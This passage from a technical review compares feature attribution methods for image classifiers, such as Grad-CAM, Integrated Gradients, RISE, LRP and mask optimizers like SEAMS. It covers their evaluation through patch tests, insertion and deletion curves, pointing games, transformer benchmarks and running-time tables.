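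RISE and mask optimization aren't among the fourteen methods. *Explaining by Removing* includes both in a framework for 26 methods that differ in how they remove features, which output they study and how they summarise the results. RISE gives each pixel the average output when that pixel is present, while extremal perturbations find a subset of pixels with a high output. In the two-pixel example, occlusion, Shapley values, RISE and the masks can all work from the same four outputs, which are 0 with both pixels hidden and 1 otherwise. They disagree only because they summarise those outputs differently. This framework leaves out modified backpropagation, so neither account covers all three families.

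### Tests with patches of known effect

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, recreated the two-pixel situation in a network trained on ImageNet. They started from an image of random noise and used gradient descent to generate patches with a controlled effect on the output. This avoids guessing which parts of a photograph the network uses. They ran four tests:

- One patch supports a class and a second patch has no effect on it. The map should leave the second patch blank.
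- Two patches support two different classes. The map should move from one patch to the other when the class changes.
- A single patch supports one class and has no effect on another. The maps for the two classes should differ.
- Two patches support the same class, and either alone gives the same output as both. The test measures the correlation between the scores of the two patches, which is high if a method shares the credit.

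Lower values are better in the first three columns.

| Method | Patch without effect | Two classes, two patches | Two classes, one patch | Correlation between interchangeable patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbations | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.759 | −0.680 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.050 | 0.243 |
| IBA | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.295 | −0.223 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.344 | 0.759 | 0.212 |
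| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.469 | 0.684 | 0.310 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.979 | 0.703 |

The last column confirms the prediction for masks. Extremal perturbations, which search for the smallest sufficient region, usually marked one interchangeable patch and left out the other. Guided Backpropagation seems to share credit between the patches best, but it also marks patches that have no effect, so Khakzar and colleagues warn against reading its high correlation as fair sharing.

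When the image contained only one patch, extremal perturbations marked it even for a class it didn't affect, probably because the search has to keep a fixed area and finds nothing better in the noise. Users can't tell this from the mask alone, so they should also check whether the class score inside the mask reaches its target.

The first test favours methods that remove parts of the image, because it defines "no effect" by removing the whole patch. The output may still respond to small changes inside that patch, so the gradient's 0.835 isn't necessarily an error. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, scored 1.03. This is stronger evidence of an error, because a patch whose removal never changes the output has a Shapley value of zero. Removals that should have had no effect did change the output by about 7 percent on average, but that is too little to explain DeepSHAP's score.

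### What contributions reveal about small changes

A positive contribution does not reliably show that increasing the feature would raise the output. People often make this inference, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that it can be no better than guessing.

Suppose two networks each take a single pixel as input, the pixel has the value 1, and the baseline is black, with the value 0. The first network's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the pixel brightens. The second's rises from 0 to 1.5 at a pixel value of 0.5, then falls to 1 at a pixel value of 1. Both outputs are 1 higher than at the baseline, so any method whose scores add up to that difference gives the pixel a score of 1 in both networks. But making the pixel slightly brighter raises the first network's output and lowers the second's.

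The theorem applies to methods that are linear as well as complete. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have both properties. There are two further conditions:

- The baseline must have some weight outside the range of changes that the user asks about. A black baseline meets this condition for a bright pixel but not for one that is almost black.
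- The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the image with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough.

Under these conditions, a test that uses only the scores can't guarantee a rate of correct detections higher than its rate of false alarms. This is a worst-case result over all the models in the class, and the test might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. On the three image datasets, Integrated Gradients and an approximation of Shapley values performed close to guessing, but so did the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. On tabular data, these last three sometimes did much better. The image experiments changed one pixel at a time, by up to 10 percent of its range, so they provide little evidence about whether a map can identify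 an important region.

The gradient is guaranteed to show whether the output responds to small enough changes in a feature. That doesn't make it better in general, since in the two-pixel example it fails to show that the output depends on the pixels.

The theorem doesn't apply to mask optimization, because mask values don't add up to the change in output. In the network where either pixel is enough, the deletion mask removes two whole pixels, but the output changes by only 1. RISE scores aren't complete either. Bilodeau and colleagues list both methods among those that have outperformed Integrated Gradients and Shapley values in many experiments, but add that nobody has proved when these methods are reliable.

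A similar limit applies to masks of zeros and ones. The best mask depends only on the network's outputs for the original image and its filled copies. Two networks can give the same outputs for all of those images but respond in opposite ways when a pixel gets slightly brighter. So a mask can show that a region is enough with a given fill, but not which small change would raise the score.

For questions about specific changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the changes and running the network. About 20,000 runs can test whether changing ten pixels by 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent, with a detection rate above 90 percent and no false alarms, provided that the output can't change faster than a known limit. In the worst case, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method is practical for a suspected watermark of a few pixels but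 not for a whole photograph.

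## How the three families compare in tests and in cost

Researchers have no correct map to compare with, so they rank attribution methods mainly by removing and restoring pixels or by checking whether the map highlights the labelled object.

### Insertion and deletion curves

The deletion test removes pixels in order from highest score to lowest, and the insertion test starts with an image made entirely of fill and restores pixels in the same order. Both tests measure the class probability after each step, plot it against the share of pixels removed or restored, and take the area under the curve as the result. A good map gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

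Suppose a picture has four equal regions, two with a goldfish and two with only background, and the class probability is 1 if at least one fish is visible and 0 otherwise. One map ranks both fish regions above the background. Another ranks one fish region first and the other last. A preservation mask might produce the second ranking if it marks only one fish.

| Map | Probability during deletion | Area | Probability during insertion | Area |
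|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fish first | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| One fish first, the other last | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |

The two maps score the same on insertion because one fish is enough to restore the class, but the second scores worse on deletion because it leaves a fish in place until the last step. A preservation mask can therefore score very well on insertion and badly on deletion, even if the search worked perfectly.

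Some papers use "deletion" for a different test. In their main comparisons, Wróbel and colleagues and *What Pixels Are Enough?*, the SEAMS paper, remove the lowest-scoring pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. If the fill is the same, this test uses the same images as insertion, since removing the lowest-scoring 90 percent of the pixels leaves the same picture as restoring the top 10 percent. SEAMS came first on both tests, which is little more evidence than coming first on one.

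Insertion tends to favour broad maps. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, tested maps for segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. On one of their two image collections, they removed the fifth of the object's pixels that scored highest in each map. The average class probability inside the object fell by 45 percent with an occlusion map, but by only 22 percent with a map of gradients times activations. When they restored the same share of pixels to an empty image, the order reversed. The gain was 0.10 with the occlusion map, 0.23 with the gradient map and 0.28 with a version of Grad-CAM. The deletion result is also biased, in favour of occlusion maps, because they already record how far the probability falls when each region is covered.

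The fill for removed pixels also affects these tests. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* introduces ROAD, a procedure that makes removed pixels less conspicuous by estimating each one from its neighbours with linear interpolation and adding noise. Researchers can remove either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring pixels first.

When interpolation fills in the removed pixels, the result depends on how the remaining pixels are spread out. In the SEAMS transfer test, a random tenth of the pixels preserved 52 percent on ViT-S/16, while a box of the same size in the centre preserved 14 percent. This favours maps with scattered high scores when the test keeps the highest-scoring pixels. Compact maps should do better when the test removes those pixels, because the interpolation then has to fill a large hole.

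Maps with negative scores also benefit when a test removes the lowest-scoring pixels first. Those pixels count against the class, so removing them can raise its probability above the value for the original image. A mask with values from 0 to 1 can't mark pixels that count against the class.

### The pointing game and its energy-based version

The pointing game uses only the highest point of the map. In their August 2026 benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues counted a hit if this point fell inside a box around the object. The boxes covered 59 percent of the image on average, so a random point would hit about 59 percent of the time. A score of 0.65 is therefore only slightly better than chance, and a score of 1.00 doesn't show that the map follows the object's outline.

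The energy-based pointing game uses every score on the map. In the benchmark's version, it is the share of the total absolute score that falls on the object:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{u\,\in\,\text{object}} |R_u|}{\sum_{u} |R_u|}$$

Nishankar and colleagues measured this against the object's exact outline. The outlines enclosed 18 percent of the image on average, so a uniform map would score 0.18. Like the ordinary pointing game, this version penalises maps that correctly mark evidence outside the object. Because it uses absolute values, it also penalises maps that assign negative values to a competing object.

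Results from different papers aren't comparable unless they use the same kind of reference region. Gradient times input on ViT-B/16 scored 0.55 when Wróbel and colleagues measured the energy inside boxes, but 0.31 in the benchmark, which used outlines. If their boxes covered about as much of the image as the benchmark's boxes did, 0.55 is no better than the score of a uniform map.

### The 2019 pointing game results

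The best-known comparison on convolutional networks is by Fong and colleagues, who ran nine procedures in one software library. They computed a map for every labelled class in 4,952 test images from PASCAL VOC 2007 and about 50,000 from COCO. The table gives the hit rates in percent, including the rate for a baseline that always points at the centre of the image.

| Method | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | VOC, ResNet-50, difficult images | COCO, ResNet-50 |
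|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 42.4 | 27.8 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 56.8 | 35.0 |
| DeconvNet | 67.5 | 68.6 | 44.7 | 30.0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 75.9 | 77.2 | 59.4 | 42.1 |
| Excitation Backprop | 77.1 | 84.4 | 70.8 | 49.6 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 79.9 | 90.7 | 82.1 | 58.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 82.3 | 57.3 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 78.8 | 54.7 |
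| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 78.7 | 56.5 |

On VOC with ResNet-50, the best method from each of the three families scored between 86 and 91 percent. Grad-CAM scored almost as high as the top method, with a tiny fraction of the computation a mask search needs. DeconvNet scored slightly worse than always choosing the centre of the image.

The pictures often contain several classes, so the results also depend on how well a method tells those classes apart. The contrastive version of Excitation Backprop scored 6 points higher than the ordinary one on ResNet-50 and 11 points higher on the difficult images. On VGG-16 it gained only 3 points, which fits the prediction by Sixt and colleagues that this method would struggle in networks with several fully connected layers. Extremal perturbations ranked first on VGG-16 but not on ResNet-50.

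An extremal mask has no single highest point because it is nearly binary. Fong and colleagues therefore ran the search for four areas, added the masks together and blurred the sum. They used areas from 2.5 to 20 percent of the image for VOC and from 1.8 to 10 percent for COCO, where the objects are smaller. This choice relies on some knowledge of the objects' size, which the other methods didn't use. Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 masks were not competitive in this test.

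### How much of the gap comes from the layer

Grad-CAM scored 18 points higher than the gradient on VOC with ResNet-50, but it explains only the part of the network above the last convolutional layer, while a gradient map goes back through every layer to the pixels. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, therefore applied each method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer.

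They joined four pictures of different classes into a two-by-two grid, using only pictures that the network had classified with at least 99 percent confidence. For each class, they measured the share of the map's positive scores that fell on that class's picture. A uniform map scores 0.25.

The same team tested seven convolutional networks in a longer study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). When they applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input at the pixels, the positive scores fell on the wrong pictures nearly as often as on the right one. At the last convolutional layer, both methods located the right picture about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did poorly at earlier layers. Much of its usual advantage therefore comes from the layer where it is applied rather than from its formula.

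On VGG-19, blurring an Integrated Gradients map also made it more accurate than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The blur was Gaussian, with a standard deviation of about 64 pixels, and was applied to the pixel-level map of a 448 by 448 image. The map evidently contained the correct location, but noise hid it. Blurring gradient times input also helped on VGG-19, but not on networks with batch normalization, a layer that centres its inputs around zero. Rao and colleagues think this centring makes the signs of the scores nearly random.

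The grid test can penalise a correct map, because the network may use two pictures for one class if they share features, as two breeds of dog do. Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter version in which the network processes each picture separately, so a picture can't affect the outputs for the others. They also put the same class in two of the four corners. Grad-CAM marked both pictures of that class, although only one could influence the output, because it averages the gradient over the whole grid. Most gradient methods scored almost perfectly on the stricter test, including some that did badly on the ordinary grid.

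RISE did poorly in every version, probably because 1,000 masks were too few to average out the credit that irrelevant pixels get by chance.

The most accurate method in the ordinary grid test was LRP with the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers, the z-plus rule in most of the convolutional layers, and a separate rule in the first convolutional layer. It did well at all three depths. As described earlier, such a mixture can distinguish one region from another even if it loses the class within a region, and the grid test only measures whether the attribution falls in the right quarter. When Rao and colleagues replaced z-plus with the gamma rule, the results depended strongly on gamma, so the claim that LRP localizes well applies only to particular settings.

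### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues shows how far such rankings carry over to transformers. They tested 13 methods on ResNet-50 and seven transformers, using the same 1,000 images and explaining each network's predicted class. The benchmark mainly compares gradient, Grad-CAM and query methods, because it includes no mask optimizer and only one relevance propagation method, AttnLRP, which they tested only on ViT-B/16.

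The table shows part of the results. Sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly, so lower is better.

| Method | Pointing game, ResNet-50 | Pointing game, ViT-B/16 | Pointing game, EfficientViT-B2 | Sensitivity, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 2.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
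| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 1.94 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.83 | – | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

Rankings of the methods in the pointing game had an average correlation of only 0.35 between networks (95 percent interval 0.21 to 0.48), where shuffled rankings would give 0 and identical ones 1. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, the correlation was 0.17. A method that does best on a convolutional network may therefore not do well on a transformer with a very different design.

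However, small differences in score account for part of the disagreement. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods scored at least 0.92, so differences of one or two points determine their order. The sampling error may also be larger than expected for 1,000 images. For five of the transformers, 53 of the 55 scores are multiples of 0.02, which would be extremely unlikely with 1,000 images but normal with 50. If those scores come from about 50 images, a score of 0.8 has a standard error of almost 6 points. The collapse of Grad-CAM on EfficientViT is too large to be sampling error, but many smaller changes in rank could be.

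The leading methods do less well on the energy-based pointing game. Nishankar and colleagues computed it for six methods, all based on gradients or Grad-CAM, and no average exceeded 0.60. Grad-CAM had perfect pointing game scores on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2, but only 51 to 60 percent of its energy fell on the object. VarGrad, the variance of noisy gradients, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. There are no such results for query methods, so the benchmark doesn't show whether they do better.

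RISE had the best average rank for stability across the networks, with a sensitivity of 0.19 to 0.44, compared with 1.27 to 3.18 for LIME. But this stability is weak evidence of quality, because the background level described earlier makes RISE maps nearly uniform, and a nearly uniform map can hardly change. On a scale where 0 means that every pixel has the same score, RISE maps scored 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.76 to 0.90 for LIME. Attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices through the layers, was even more stable on ViT-B/16, with a sensitivity of 0.09, but its pointing game score of 0.64 was close to chance.

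A few images can also dominate a method's average sensitivity. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that uses higher derivatives, had an average sensitivity of about 18 on 100 images with ViT-B/16, but the median was 2 and one image reached 523.

The benchmark provides little evidence about faithfulness. Its main measure covers small random sets of values in the image and correlates their total score with the change in output. Every average correlation was between −0.07 and 0.09, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). Each set contained 224 values, less than half a percent of the image, so the output may barely have changed. On a second measure, Grad-CAM's score was positive on ResNet-50 and negative on MaxViT-S.

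### Mask optimizers on a vision transformer

The SEAMS paper includes the comparison that the benchmark lacks. It tests ten methods, including three mask optimizers, on ViT-B/16 with images that the network classifies correctly. For SEAMS, the researchers ran three 500-step searches per image and took the median of the three masks at each pixel.

The table gives the ROAD results in percent. The first two columns show the average class probability when only the top 10 or 20 percent of pixels are kept. The last two show the area under the curve when the lowest-scoring pixels are removed first (higher is better) and when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first (lower is better).

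| Method | Top 10% kept | Top 20% kept | Lowest removed first | Highest removed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 39.7 |
| DAVE | 56.4 | 70.7 | 76.7 | 64.7 |
| AttnLRP | 54.8 | 71.8 | 76.6 | 66.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.0 | 75.3 | 83.1 | 51.2 |
| iGOS++ | 42.8 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 27.4 |
| Chefer LRP | 30.8 | 56.8 | 71.6 | 23.2 |
| Gradient times input | 27.5 | 64.8 | 79.6 | 55.1 |
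| LeGrad | 26.0 | 53.4 | 71.3 | 23.2 |
| Extremal perturbations | 23.7 | 47.7 | 70.4 | 44.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 14.3 | 38.8 | 65.8 | 52.7 |

Chefer LRP and LeGrad both compute their maps from attention matrices and gradients. Each map has one value per patch, and the software then enlarges the map to fit the image.

When only 10 percent of the pixels remain, SEAMS comes first, 18 points ahead of DAVE. That gap is far larger than sampling error, and SEAMS also led by 17 points on a second transformer, DeiT-III-B/16. Its lead shrinks to 5 points when 20 percent of the pixels remain, with Integrated Gradients second. Integrated Gradients comes first over the whole curve, probably helped by its negative scores.

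When the highest-scoring pixels are removed first, the order is almost reversed. Chefer LRP and LeGrad are best, iGOS++ is third and SEAMS is fourth, while DAVE and AttnLRP come last. The interpolation in ROAD probably explains part of this. Patch-level maps and smooth masks leave large holes. DAVE and AttnLRP score individual pixels, so more of the pixels they remove may have neighbours from which the interpolation can rebuild them. SEAMS has the additional problem shown by the goldfish example, because nothing in its method makes it mark evidence that the network doesn't need.

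SEAMS's lead is also smaller on a private collection of retinal photographs with ConvNeXt-Small, a convolutional network. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, SEAMS scored 65.9, SmoothGrad 62.8 and AttnLRP 62.2, and the difference between SEAMS and SmoothGrad wasn't statistically significant. SmoothGrad had come last in the same kind of test on ViT-B/16.

### Is SEAMS scored on its own objective?

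SEAMS searches for pixels that preserve the class probability. The 10 percent test keeps only the pixels a method ranks highest and measures the same probability on the same network. The test fills in the removed pixels differently, and the SEAMS search doesn't target exactly 10 percent, but the two tasks are so similar that it isn't surprising for SEAMS to beat methods designed for other goals.

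The older optimizers complicate this objection, because having an objective that matches the test was not enough for them to do well on it. Extremal perturbations also search for a region that preserves the class, and they used as many network passes as SEAMS in this comparison, but they scored 23.7, less than gradient times input. iGOS++, which optimizes for both deletion and preservation, scored 42.8, less than AttnLRP.

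But the low scores of extremal perturbations don't answer the objection to SEAMS either, because the fill puts them at a disadvantage. An extremal mask consists of smooth disks, much like the centre box that preserved only 14 percent on ViT-S/16. SEAMS adjusts every pixel separately, so it can keep scattered pixels from which the interpolation rebuilds more of the image. The researchers also ran a test with the average colour as the fill, removing 0 to 90 percent of the pixels, lowest-scoring first. Extremal perturbations scored 55.7 in that test, slightly more than AttnLRP and Integrated Gradients, so at least part of their poor result with interpolation seems to come from the test. An almost binary mask also doesn't usefully rank the pixels outside it, which matters if the test keeps more pixels than the mask covers.

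This last problem affects SEAMS too. On 100 images, a 50-step search scored 79.6 in the 10 percent test, and a 500-step search scored 73.1. The longer search should have scored better if the test simply measured the objective. The researchers explain that a longer search makes the mask sparser, which leaves more of the top 10 percent unranked.

Scoring the masks on another network removes the most direct form of the advantage. In the transfer test, SEAMS masks still did better than Integrated Gradients maps when both were made for the other network, with 60 percent against 41 percent on ViT-S/16 and 54 percent against 28 percent on ConvNeXt-Tiny.

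However, the transferred masks beat random scattered pixels by only 9 or 10 points. Integrated Gradients did worse than random pixels even on the network it explained, with 28 percent on ViT-S/16. The 10 percent test partly measures how well the kept pixels let the fill restore the picture, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a map is wrong. The main comparison on ViT-B/16 doesn't include this random control. SEAMS is probably the best of the ten for finding a small set of pixels that preserves an output, but these results don't support using it for every purpose.

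In another experiment, the researchers changed only the pixels that each map ranked in the top 5 percent, by amounts chosen to make the network fail. On ViT-B/16, the attack succeeded on 98.8 percent of images with Integrated Gradients and on 85.2 percent with SEAMS. They count the lower rate as better because the evidence is harder to disturb. But someone looking for the pixels the network is most sensitive to would prefer the map with the higher rate.

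### Running time

The table combines times from the August 2026 benchmark, mostly averaged over eight networks, with times from the SEAMS comparison. AttnLRP's time is for ViT-B/16 only. The values in the last column apply when images are processed one at a time.

| Method | Time per map | Measured in | Time for 1,000 maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 21 ms | Benchmark | 21 seconds |
| Gradient times input | 22 ms | Benchmark | 22 seconds |
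| Grad-CAM | 27 ms | Benchmark | 27 seconds |
| Gradient | 32 ms | Benchmark | 32 seconds |
| AttnLRP | 57 ms | Benchmark | 1 minute |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 s | Benchmark | 8 minutes |
| RISE | 0.67 s | Benchmark | 11 minutes |
| DAVE | 1.1 s | SEAMS comparison | 18 minutes |
| LIME | 1.5 s | Benchmark | 25 minutes |
| SEAMS, 50 steps | 4.9 s | SEAMS comparison | 1.4 hours |
| Occlusion | 11 s | Benchmark | 3 hours |
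| iGOS++ | 22 s | SEAMS comparison | 6 hours |
| Extremal perturbations | 40 s | SEAMS comparison | 11 hours |
| SEAMS, 500 steps | 49 s | SEAMS comparison | 14 hours |

Only large differences in this table are meaningful. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image, so it can't really be faster than a single gradient. The benchmark's times for the fastest methods must therefore include unrelated overhead. The two studies also used different hardware and settings, and Integrated Gradients took 0.48 seconds in the benchmark but 1.2 seconds in the SEAMS comparison.

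The times for query methods depend mainly on the number of queries. Nishankar and colleagues don't say how many masks they used for RISE, which took 0.67 seconds. With the usual 4,000 masks, that would mean classifying about 6,000 images per second, so they may have used far fewer. If they did, their results understate the time RISE needs and the accuracy it can reach. Occlusion took 16 times as long as RISE, although it can work with a few hundred queries. A very small step or less efficient batching could explain the difference.

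Among the mask searches, SEAMS at 500 steps and extremal perturbations each used 6,000 forward and backward passes, while iGOS++ used about 5,500 and took roughly half the time. Shortening the SEAMS search to 50 steps reduced the number of passes to 600. On the same 100 images, this shorter search still scored 19 points higher than DAVE in the 10 percent test, but it took more than four times as long.

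These figures exclude the time for setting up a method, which for a trained mask network is most of the cost.

### Access, tuning and repeatability

Query methods are the only option for someone who can see only a network's outputs. If gradients are available, a mask search is easy to move between architectures. The SEAMS researchers used the same settings on ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, but they couldn't run the original Chefer LRP software on DeiT-III-B/16, even though this network is closely related to ViT-B/16.

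All three families need some tuning. LRP has constants to set in its rules, and the query and mask methods require choosing a fill for hidden pixels and a number of queries or optimization steps. Extremal perturbations were designed to avoid balancing penalty terms, but they still needed different mask areas for VOC and COCO in the pointing game.

Even a simple method's results can depend on its implementation. Nishankar and colleagues measured an average sensitivity of 1.94 for Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 with a standard library, and 0.27 with their own minimal implementation on a smaller set of images. They attribute the difference to the software and the choice of layer.

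Repeating a calculation on the same image shows how much the map varies between runs, not how much it changes when the image changes slightly. A method without random steps, such as gradient times input or AttnLRP, gives the same map every time apart from rounding. Its map can still change a lot when the image changes a little. Gradient times input, for example, had a sensitivity of 3.29 on ViT-B/16. RISE and SEAMS both involve random steps, so their maps vary from run to run. For SEAMS, taking the median of several masks reduces this variation but multiplies the computation.

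Query methods are not always more stable than gradient methods. In the segmentation tests by Sakib and colleagues, the correlation between maps made before and after small changes to the image was 0.98 for gradients times activations and 0.82 to 0.83 for occlusion. The gradient maps came from a layer inside the network, which probably made them less noisy than maps at the pixels. Neither that study nor the August 2026 benchmark measured how much a mask optimizer's result changes when the image changes slightly.
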